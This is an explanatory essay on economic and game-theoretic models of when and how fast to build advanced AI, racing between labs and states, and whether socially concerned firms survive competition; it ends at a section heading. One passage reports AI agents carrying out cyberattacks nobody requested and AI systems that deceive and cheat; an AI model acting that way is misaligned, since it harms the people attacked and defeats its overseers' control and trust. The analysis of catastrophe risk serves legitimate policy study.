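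The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI would prevent 20 million of those deaths each year, delaying it by a year would mean 20 million more deaths. An AI disaster that killed everyone would kill 8.2 billion people, so each percentage point of risk adds 82 million expected deaths. Someone who counts only people alive now, and counts every life equally, should therefore be willing to accept up to 0.24 percentage points of extra risk to get AI a year sooner. By the same calculation, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.24 points.

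| Lives AI would save each year | Whose lives count | Lives lost in a disaster | Extra risk worth accepting to gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | People alive now | 8.2 billion | 0.24 points |
| 62 million | People alive now | 8.2 billion | 0.76 points |
| 20 million | Also 100 billion future people | 108 billion | 0.018 points |
| 20 million | Also 100 trillion future people | 100 trillion | 0.00002 points |

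The last two rows assume 100 million births a year, for a thousand years and a million years respectively. Counting future people greatly increases the harm from a disaster but not the harm from delay, because people born later would have AI in either case. As Bostrom notes, he showed in 2003 that, by this standard, even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction.

The one good reply in favour of speed is that humanity faces other dangers while it waits, and advanced AI might remove them. If those dangers carried a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, a year's delay would have to lower the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, no matter how many future people one counted. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs these two kinds of risk and finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent from AI could easily be rational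 for humanity. He adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

Counting years of life instead of lives weakens the case for speed. If each person saved gained 10 years and the average person alive had 40 left to lose, the figure in the first row would fall to 0.06 points.

A lab might also count the lives its technology saves but not the lives it endangers. It would still have some reason to be careful, since a disaster would end the benefits too. If AI would save 20 million lives a year over the next 50 years, a disaster would prevent it from saving a billion lives. Such a lab would accept up to 2 percentage points of extra risk to have the technology a year sooner, about eight times as much as a lab that also counted the people a disaster would kill.

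### Growth against extinction

Economists have asked how much risk faster growth could justify. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) gives the best-known answer. In the simplest model of Jones's 2023 working paper, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. Since the growth rate is ten times the risk, AI is worth using until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

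How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Consumption would have to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33 per cent. At γ = 2, well-being approaches a ceiling, and a 57 per cent rise is enough, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total risk of 4 per cent. If the annual risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, growth would be only five times the risk, and it would be best not to use AI at all.

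In Jones's second model, people take a single risk when they adopt AI, and AI can also lengthen their lives. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% |

At γ = 2, even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent. Longer lives matter much more because, unlike extra consumption, they don't lose value as people get richer. The medical benefits Amodei emphasizes are therefore a stronger reason to take risks than economic growth is.

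In this model, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 7 to 3 per cent if AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives. If AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent. Counting future people favours caution in the cost-of-delay example but not here, because Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, and without AI future generations would never get the longer lives. If they would get them anyway, a year sooner or later, their gains are a reason to build AI at some point but not to build it now. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk, but his model leaves out that option. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds pauses, and after correcting an error in his code in 2025, he found that some pauses were worthwhile.

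### Bostrom's operation

Bostrom does consider timing. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive now have about 40 years left on average. If AI could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400 years. Launching at once would then give them a higher life expectancy than never launching if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that everyone dies. This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

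The limits are much lower if people can wait for a safer launch. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before AI, m₁ the rate after it, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's equations imply that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and a risk that shrinks by 10 per cent a year (r = 0.105), the threshold is 18.6 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best delay is eight months. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that delays are longest when safety work makes moderate progress. At a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best delay is zero if the risk shrinks by 1 per cent a year, 2.6 years if it shrinks by 50 per cent, and less than 10 months if it shrinks by 99 per cent.

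These short delays depend heavily on a simplified death rate of 1 in 40 a year. That rate gives the right average lifespan, but it implies that 205 million people will die next year, more than three times the actual number. At the actual rate of 0.76 per cent, the threshold in the example falls to about 6 per cent and the wait grows from eight months to about 11 years, or nearer nine if the rate rose to 1 per cent as the people now alive grew older. The wait is shorter if life after AI would be twice as good and people discount the future at 3 per cent a year. Bostrom's answer is then to launch immediately, while the actual death rate gives a wait of a little over two years.

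The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the delay further. Some people with less time left disagree, including the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls this kind of accelerationism "abhorrent" and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom draws no policy conclusion and leaves the question of future people for later work.

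### From large benefits to a faster lab

All these calculations assume that one decision-maker can set the arrival date, but a single lab usually controls much less. Bostrom observes that it is unclear which lab is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. If the leading lab is two months ahead and its rivals would continue at the same speed without it, its work brings the benefits forward by two months. In the example, this saves 3.3 million lives but justifies only 0.04 percentage points of extra risk. A lab in second place doesn't bring the benefits forward at all unless it overtakes the leader or prompts it to speed up. As in the research race, much of what a lab gains by speeding up may be success that a rival would otherwise have had.

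A lab can also affect when AI's benefits arrive through its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A lab could then bring the benefits forward by more than its own lead, but it would also share responsibility for the risks its rivals take to catch up.

Building AI sooner does not always bring cures sooner, either. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that new drugs typically take 7 to 8 years to get through American and European regulators. If that wait stayed the same, AI that came a year earlier would still bring each cure a year earlier. But if regulators could assess only a limited number of drugs, many of the extra candidates would join a queue, and the argument for building AI quickly would be weaker. Amodei warns that AI will overload the system unless governments reform it. A lab that wanted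 to save lives might then do more good by helping with that reform than by training its next model sooner.

Whether haste endangers the benefits matters even more. In Gan's racing scenario, another month's delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points. The delay would lose 1.7 million lives in the example, so about a hundredth of that reduction, 0.02 points, would be enough to justify it. But Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If that chance were below 0.24 per cent, a year's delay would lose more lives among people now living than it saved, even if it removed the risk entirely. Much of the disagreement about speed is therefore about how large the danger is and how much of it a delay would remove, rather than how good AI will be.

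Larger benefits do little to settle whether to build AI quickly, because they increase both the loss from waiting and the loss from failure. If risk falls by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a launch threshold of 6.4 per cent when people can expect 60 more years of life after a successful launch, 18.6 per cent when they can expect 1,400, and 19.2 per cent when they can expect to live for ever. Bostrom also finds that making quality of life a thousand times better, instead of a few times better, hardly changes the best launch date.

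### Slowing down for the same benefits

Amodei wrote in 2024 that he focused on risks because they were the only obstacles to a good future. In September 2026 he concluded that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, without halting progress, and he proposed a plan for doing so. He still believed in the benefits, but AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

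He also thought that extra time had become more useful. A slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, he thought, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can now study systems that deceive and cheat, and another year or two of this work could "greatly reduce the risk". Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion from his own models. He would move quickly until AI is capable enough to matter, then pause for a few months or years before using it fully, since researchers learn fastest once they have the actual system. He prefers that the leading lab pause by giving up some of its lead, although a lead of a few months allows only a short pause.

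In the example, a two-year delay leads to 40 million deaths, but it saves as many lives in expectation if it lowers the risk by half a percentage point. If the risk were 10 per cent, two years of safety work would have to remove only a twentieth of it. The delay might even be shorter than the time otherwise lost to an accident or a public backlash. That would fit the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" from *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026).

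Amodei still rejects a full stop, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If the risk stays large however carefully labs work, a year or two may be far too short. Bostrom worries instead that a badly designed pause might move development to less careful developers, or let chips and algorithms improve until progress resumes in a dangerous leap. People would be harmed by the delay and also face a greater risk.

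## Caring who wins as a reason to race

A lab that cares about the outcome has a reason to hurry if a pause would hand AI development to less careful people, even when its work doesn't make any benefit arrive sooner. Someone will build advanced AI, the argument goes, so a well-meaning lab should try to build it before a reckless company or an oppressive government does. In the research race, slight distrust of a rival could add more to a lab's incentive than the wish to have the discovery sooner. That race involved no danger, but when haste makes a disaster more likely, a lab and its rivals must each decide how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning.

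### Whom the labs want to beat

OpenAI began partly with this argument. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. Musk later left, and in 2023 he started another AI company, xAI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) describes xAI as Musk's attempt to correct for OpenAI as well as Google.

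Dario Amodei sees states as the rivals that matter most. In his November 2026 essay, he rejects a full stop to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He does not apply the same reasoning to other companies. He writes that Anthropic's strategy relies on leading by example rather than rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

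Altman has also said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) before authoritarian states do, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) report in *Against racing to AGI*. They define AGI as AI that is at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task. The fear is that whoever controls AGI first could gain a decisive strategic advantage, or enough power to dominate everyone else.

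### How much safety a lab would give up

Suppose that two labs are equally likely to win, and that the winner's AI is safe with a probability of 90 per cent. If it is not safe, the result is a disaster worth zero to both labs. Each lab values its own safe win at 1 and its rival's at v. One lab can raise its chance of winning to 60 per cent by speeding up, but safety then falls to s whoever wins, perhaps because the rival skips some tests to keep up. The lab gains from speeding up if

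s × (0.6 + 0.4v) > 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5v).

If a rival's win is worth 80 per cent of its own, the lab accepts any safety level above 88 per cent. If a rival's win is worth only 20 per cent, it accepts anything above 79 per cent. (If only its own safety fell and the rival's stayed at 90 per cent, the limits would be 87 and 78 per cent.)

The rival can make the same calculation. It now has a 40 per cent chance of winning and can return to 50 per cent by speeding up too. The last column of the table shows how far safety could fall if each lab in turn gave up as much as it was willing to.

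| Value of a rival's safe win | Lowest safety the first lab accepts | Lowest safety after the rival responds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 79% | 69% |
| 0 | 75% | 60% |

In the fourth row, the labs again have even odds of winning, but the chance of disaster has risen from 10 to 31 per cent and each lab's expected value has fallen from 0.54 to 0.41. Both may have acted out of sincere concern about what the other would do with the technology. The figures are limits on what the labs would accept, and real haste might reduce safety by less. A lab that does not care who wins gives up no safety, however much it values the technology.

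### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model the outcome of this kind of competition in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams building AI has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

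A team's own safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and another team's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad the team thinks a rival's success would be. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the example, a rival's win is worth 80 per cent of one's own, so e is 0.2. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a weak team can easily win by skipping precautions.

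Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all the teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Each extra win replaces a rival's, which is a gain of s × e. But the team is also less safe in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

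s = µ/(en),

and the teams choose complete safety if µ is at least en. Doubling either the enmity or the number of teams therefore halves the level of safety, once it is below 1.

If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the largest risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage over the runner-up, Δ. To win, the runner-up would have to set its safety level Δ below the leader's level s. Winning that way would be worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader can therefore choose s = Δ/e, up to the same maximum, without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With an advantage of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe if enmity e is 0.2, but only 25 per cent safe if it is 0.8.

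The table gives the chance of disaster under these formulas when µ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 75% | 80% | 79% |

Greater enmity increases risk in every case, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.0 per cent with five teams and 4.7 per cent with two, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

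The risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capabilities, not even their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities or only their own depends on µ and the enmity, e. In the table, knowing everyone's is safer. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 0.8, the risk is 35 per cent when teams know everyone's capabilities and 27 per cent when each knows only its own.

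*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this further by letting the winner depend partly on luck. Teams that learn about each other may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut corners if they find they are close. In a highly decisive race, where a small lead nearly guarantees victory, the second effect is larger and public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. In less decisive races, public knowledge makes everyone better off.

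### When the rival seems less careful

Enmity is about what happens if a rival succeeds. A lab may worry more that its rival will fail, because it expects the rival to take less care. Tan calls the result the "Saviour's Trap".

In Tan's model, two players can deploy AGI, and the winner takes everything. The first to deploy pays a cost I and gains V if the AGI is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. Going first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, while letting the rival go first is worth −(1 − π)D. When both players are equally careful, the catastrophe term is the same either way and cancels out, so a player deploys as soon as πV exceeds I, no matter how large D is.

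Suppose π is 0.9, I is 1 and D is 100. A player would then deploy once V exceeded 1.1, but deployment would have a positive expected value only if V exceeded 12.2. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region".

Now suppose that a player thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.9 and its rival's with probability 0.8. The advantage of going first becomes

π_self·V − I + D·(π_self − π_rival).

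With the same numbers, the last term is 10, so the player would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. This reason to deploy gets stronger as the possible catastrophe gets worse. A lab that counts the harm to everyone has a larger D than an ordinary firm, so if it also thinks it is more careful than its rival, its concern about harm makes it hurry. Two rival labs can both believe this about themselves, but at least one of them would be wrong.

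Tan's calculation compares going first with letting the rival go first, so it applies when somebody is about to deploy. It leaves out the possibility that both wait. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes that option in a model of two states. Each can pause, which makes its AI completely safe, or race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, and both states lose C in a catastrophe. The winner's advantage, W, has the same role as enmity.

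A simplified version shows why they reach a different conclusion from Tan. Suppose the states are equally capable, and a state that races against a pausing rival always wins. If both pause, each has an expected payoff of 1 − W/2. A state that breaks the pause has an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15C. When W is 1, a state keeps to the pause if C is above 2.3, that is, if it considers a catastrophe more than 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good. When W is 0.7, a C above 1.3 is enough. But if the rival is already racing, the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent whatever the state does, so C cancels out, as it does for Tan, and racing is better.

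In the full model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses still has some chance of winning, so a large enough C can make it pause even while its rival races. They also find cases in which both states would pause if they trusted each other, and others in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Two states are most likely to race when their capabilities are nearly equal. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive.

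A closer race can be less dangerous, though. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that choose in each period whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, risk falls when the laggard catches up, because it no longer has to gamble. Risk rises when the laggard catches up if enmity is moderate, or if the laggard is too far behind to win even by cutting corners. Greater enmity never lowers the risk in this model.

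Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire, because making a risky version of the technology somewhat safer may tempt states to deploy it instead of a safer one. Larger improvements reduce the risk, and the improvement needed is smaller when enmity is high, since hostile states would have deployed the risky version anyway.

### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play a race for money, and 340 people completed the experiment. Each player ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose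 differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player earned 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company that had moved further won 100 units, worth £2. If they tied, the two companies split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and a winner's actual risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe.

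| Maximum risk | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 90% | 56% |

Over a race of nine rounds, the average length under the rules, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe, at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, could expect about 7. Unsafe is tempting because a player who chooses it just once wins the whole prize against a rival who always chooses Safe, with only a 10 per cent risk of losing it.

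Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. In one of their main regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the other player had just done so. This association was weaker in the type of regression they had planned (p = 0.057).

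The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After rounds in which only the player in question had chosen Unsafe, the estimate had the opposite sign.

Fernández Domingos and Han did not test enmity or concern for others, since players had no reason except money to prefer one winner to another, and a setback hurt only the winner. The imitation the researchers found would still matter to a lab that races for good reasons, because its rivals may respond to its speed without knowing or caring about its motives. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) finds that frontier language models playing the same game used more extreme strategies than people did.

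### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is not even in a country's own interest, and that the same reasons also count against racing on moral grounds. They begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume and revise them in three steps. The table shows one country's payoffs.

| | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
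|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision reflects several dangers that winning would not remove. Even if researchers learned to make AI do what its developers intend, someone could misuse it, a frightened rival could start a war, or people could gradually hand over control to machines. AI that could find nuclear submarines might also undermine nuclear deterrence. Laws and treaties against such dangers take time to make. Safety tests are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when they reveal a problem.

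The second revision is to the prize, because a small lead might not let the winner dominate anyone, and large leads are hard to keep when states can steal models or sabotage data centres. The third revision accounts for what countries could gain by sharing safety research and enforcing common rules.

The third revision matters most. With only the first two, racing is still at least as good as holding back whatever the rival does, and better if the rival might race. The third makes holding back the better choice if the chance that the rival will race is below two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the two-thirds threshold is illustrative, but it shows that their case depends on cooperation being both valuable and reasonably likely.

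Supporters of racing can reply that the rival will race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain of this, but they deny that anyone can be certain and argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race. In a follow-up, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They point out that neither country has the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race, and that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. This evidence covers only what outsiders can currently observe, and they accept that China may start racing if it comes to believe the United States is racing.

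Another reply is that the leader in a race could use part of its lead to make AI safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024, writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". Armstrong and colleagues' formula for a race with public information partly supports him, since a larger lead allows more safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that the leader must also want to use its lead this way, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be safe. They add that China might go to war before the United States could use its lead, and that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home.

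The argument from authoritarian rivals also depends on high enmity. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", meaning that a rival's victory is worse than annihilation. That would be an enmity above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out of their model. A lab that values people's lives could consider an authoritarian victory terrible and still think it much better than extinction, since most people would survive and might one day be free. At an enmity of 0.5, such a lab would refuse to let safety fall from 90 to 80 per cent to gain the extra ten points in the example.

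People who care who wins can also try to slow the other side down. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it works with China on AI safety. If the controls raised the more careful side's chance of winning by ten percentage points, they might not reduce safety at all. But the results of Stafford and colleagues suggest that when enmity is high, a capable rival that falls behind has more reason to cut corners.

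## Whether social concern survives among profit-seeking rivals

Critics of corporate social responsibility have long argued that competition removes firms that pursue anything except profit. If they are right, the motives of socially concerned firms hardly matter in the long run. In the models, competition does remove firms with some kinds of concern, but in a market with few sellers it can favour firms that care moderately about buyers.

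### Friedman and Becker's objection

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian compared the economy to natural selection, arguing that successful actions survive in the market whatever the people behind them intended. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms behave as if they maximized profit, even though businesspeople do not solve the economist's equations, because firms that stray too far from profitable conduct are unlikely to last.

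In *On Corporate Altruism*, Becker (2008) applied this reasoning to companies that sacrifice profit for their customers or the environment. He expected them to struggle against profit maximizers, just as a company that refuses to hire productive black workers struggles against one that hires on merit. In *Do Corporations Have a Social Responsibility Beyond Stockholder Value?*, part of an earlier exchange with Richard Posner, Becker (2005) pointed to takeovers and dismissals as further checks on managers. Posner added that spending that neither lowers costs nor improves the product puts a firm at a disadvantage, even if shareholders tolerate it.

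When firms compete on quantity, the rivals of a firm known to care about buyers produce less, and the firm can gain more from this than its concern costs. The comparison with discrimination leaves out this response, because an employer who turns away good workers has higher costs and its rivals expand.

### Objectives that spread by profit

Economists test the objection with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992. In this approach, firms from a large population meet in pairs, and each pair forms a market. Each firm chooses the output that best serves its own objective, but profit determines which objectives become more common, because profitable firms grow, survive or attract imitators. A weight on consumer surplus is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly all firms have it, any different weight earns a firm less profit and so does not spread.

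Königstein and Müller (2000), in *Why firms should care for customers*, used this approach to show that a firm can benefit from caring about its own customers' welfare as well as its profit. How much it should care depends on how closely the products compete. Let s be the effect of a rival's extra unit on a firm's price, relative to the effect of an extra unit of its own. At s = 0 each firm has a separate market, and at s = 1 the products are identical. With straight-line demand and no production costs, the stable weight on the firm's own customers is

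θ = 1 − √(1 − s²).

| s | Stable weight | Profit without concern | Profit at the stable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.160 | 0.155 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.128 | 0.104 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.111 | 0 |

Social concern only reduces profit for firms in separate markets, because they have no rival to influence. As the products become more alike, a firm gains more by making its rival cut back, and the stable weight on social concern rises. With identical products, firms face the same dilemma as owners who choose concern strategically, and selection by profit drives profits to zero.

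Concern for all consumers does not go as far. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm point out that the weight profit-seeking owners would choose, about 0.219, is also the evolutionarily stable one, so selection leads to it even if no owner chooses it deliberately. In a population where every firm has this weight and earns 0.086, a newcomer with no concern would earn only 0.079, and so would one with a weight of 0.4.

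This stability weakens somewhat if firms can also differ in whose gains they count. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm show that the outcome is then only neutrally stable, meaning that a different kind of firm can do equally well but no better. In the same population, a firm that gave its own customers a weight of 0.438 would sell as much as the others and earn the same 0.086. Such firms could become more common by chance, but not through profit alone.

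### When both kinds of firm remain

Kopel, Lamantia and Szidarovszky (2014) set out to answer Friedman and Becker directly in *Evolutionary competition in a mixed market with socially concerned firms*. In their model, a firm either maximizes only profit or also puts a fixed weight on consumer surplus, and it can switch to whichever strategy has been more profitable. They find that socially concerned firms can have larger market shares and profits than their rivals, as long as their concern is not too strong. Depending on the strength of that concern and on how the products differ, the market ends up with one type of firm or both.

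*The persistence of environmental and social strategies under emission permits* (Iannucci and Tampieri, 2024) gives formulas for the profits of each type of firm when pairs of firms meet at random. If pollution is left out, two ordinary firms earn 0.111 each.

| Weight of the concerned type | Concerned firm facing an ordinary one | Concerned firm facing another | Ordinary firm facing a concerned one | Concerned share in the long run |
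|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.122 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 100% |
| 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.057 | 0.060 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.124 | 0.041 | 0.053 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.120 | 0 | 0.040 | 18% |

Below a weight of about 0.32, a concerned firm earns more than an ordinary one against either type of rival, so concerned firms take over. Above that weight, they do well against ordinary firms but badly against each other. They spread while rare and stop when the two types earn the same on average. At a weight of 0.4, that happens when 52 per cent of firms are concerned and the average profit is 0.081.

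Planer-Friedrich and Sahm object that such mixtures arise only because the model allows just two weights. They have a point, since a firm with a weight of 0.2 that entered the 52 per cent mixture would earn 0.087, more than either existing type, and its weight would spread. But real firms may not be able to adjust their concern so finely. A company can adopt a social charter or do without one, and outsiders may see little difference between a weight of 0.2 and one of 0.4. Unequal costs can also keep both types in the market.

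The mix of concerned and ordinary firms can fail to settle if firms switch too readily. Suppose that at a weight of 0.4, a profit advantage of 0.01 multiplied the ratio of concerned to ordinary firms by about 150 in a single period. If 40 per cent of firms were concerned at first, concern would be the more profitable strategy, and the share would jump to 76 per cent. Ordinary firms would then earn more, so the share would fall to 14 per cent, then rise to 95 per cent. Kopel and colleagues likewise find that when firms are very inclined to switch, the market never settles and its path can become complicated. In this example, the share settles unless the same advantage multiplies the ratio by about 24 or more, which would take extremely hasty imitation.

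### Higher costs and more rivals

So far the concerned firm has had the same costs as its rivals, but many social commitments make production more expensive, which is the case Posner had in mind. Suppose a firm with a weight of 0.2 has a unit cost 0.03 higher than its rival's. In a two-firm market it earns 0.108, less than the 0.111 it would earn as an ordinary firm with ordinary costs, so firms of its type fail to spread. If buyers would pay about 0.006 more for its product, roughly 2 per cent of the usual price, it would earn enough for its type to begin spreading. Kopel and colleagues find that buyers' willingness to pay such a premium is crucial to the long-run survival of concerned firms.

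The number of competitors matters too. Kopel and Lamantia (2018), in *The persistence of social strategies under increasing competitive pressure*, study a market with any number of firms, in which concern may raise the cost of production. They find that as competition increases, the prospects of concerned firms first improve and then worsen. The table illustrates how this can happen by comparing the profit of a single concerned firm, again with a weight of 0.2 and an extra unit cost of 0.03, with what it would earn as one more ordinary firm.

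| Number of firms | Effect of concern on the firm's profit |
|---|---|
| 2 | −2% |
| 3 | +4% |
| 5 | +16% |
| 10 | +31% |
| 15 | +22% |
| 20 | −12% |

The concerned firm gains more from competing hard when it has more rivals that will cut back, but more rivals also bring the price closer to cost. With 20 firms, the price is only about 0.04 above the ordinary unit cost, and the extra 0.03 that concern adds to the firm's unit cost uses up three quarters of that margin. Becker's prediction therefore holds best in crowded markets where concern is expensive. If concern added no cost, the first concerned firm would gain with any number of rivals, although the gain would shrink as others copied it.

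The survival of social concern is not always good for society, since Kopel and Lamantia find that welfare can be lower when many firms adopt a social strategy than when all firms maximize profit. A likely reason is higher production costs, which use up resources without lowering prices for buyers.

### Firms that give money away or count harm

A firm might show its concern by giving part of its profit to social projects. If it always keeps nine tenths of its profit, the output that maximizes its profit also maximizes what it keeps, so the gift doesn't by itself make the firm compete harder. The firm needs buyers who will pay extra. In a duopoly with identical costs, the practice of giving away 10 per cent of profit spreads if buyers pay 0.03 more for the giving firm's product, because that firm keeps 0.112 against an ordinary rival. Once both firms give, each keeps only 0.106, but neither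 would gain by stopping, since a firm that stopped would earn 0.105. In models of such firms, a whole industry of them can be stable as long as the share they give away is small enough.

Concern about harm is less likely to survive. Under Iannucci and Tampieri's formulas, a firm that puts a weight of 0.05 on its own emissions and none on consumers earns 0.104 against an ordinary rival, after paying for some cleanup, so it dies out. Two such firms facing each other would earn 0.115 each, more than two ordinary firms, because both produce less and the price rises. But an ordinary firm facing one of them earns 0.1225. This kind of concern can therefore raise profits across an industry and still disappear from it. Aissa and Tampieri (2025) are more optimistic because profits in their model of a polluting duopoly rise with the proportion of responsible firms, which they regard as a private incentive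 for such firms to multiply.

Concern about harm can also survive alongside concern for buyers. A firm that puts a weight of 0.2 on consumer surplus can put a weight of up to about 0.09 on its emissions and still drive out ordinary firms. Iannucci and Tampieri find that a market for emission permits makes this easier, since responsible firms emit less and need fewer permits. Tightening the limit on emissions helps profit-seeking firms instead. The survival of firms with both concerns offers limited reassurance about the harm, because the survivors are mostly firms whose concern for buyers makes them expand.

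### Who compares whom, and how soon

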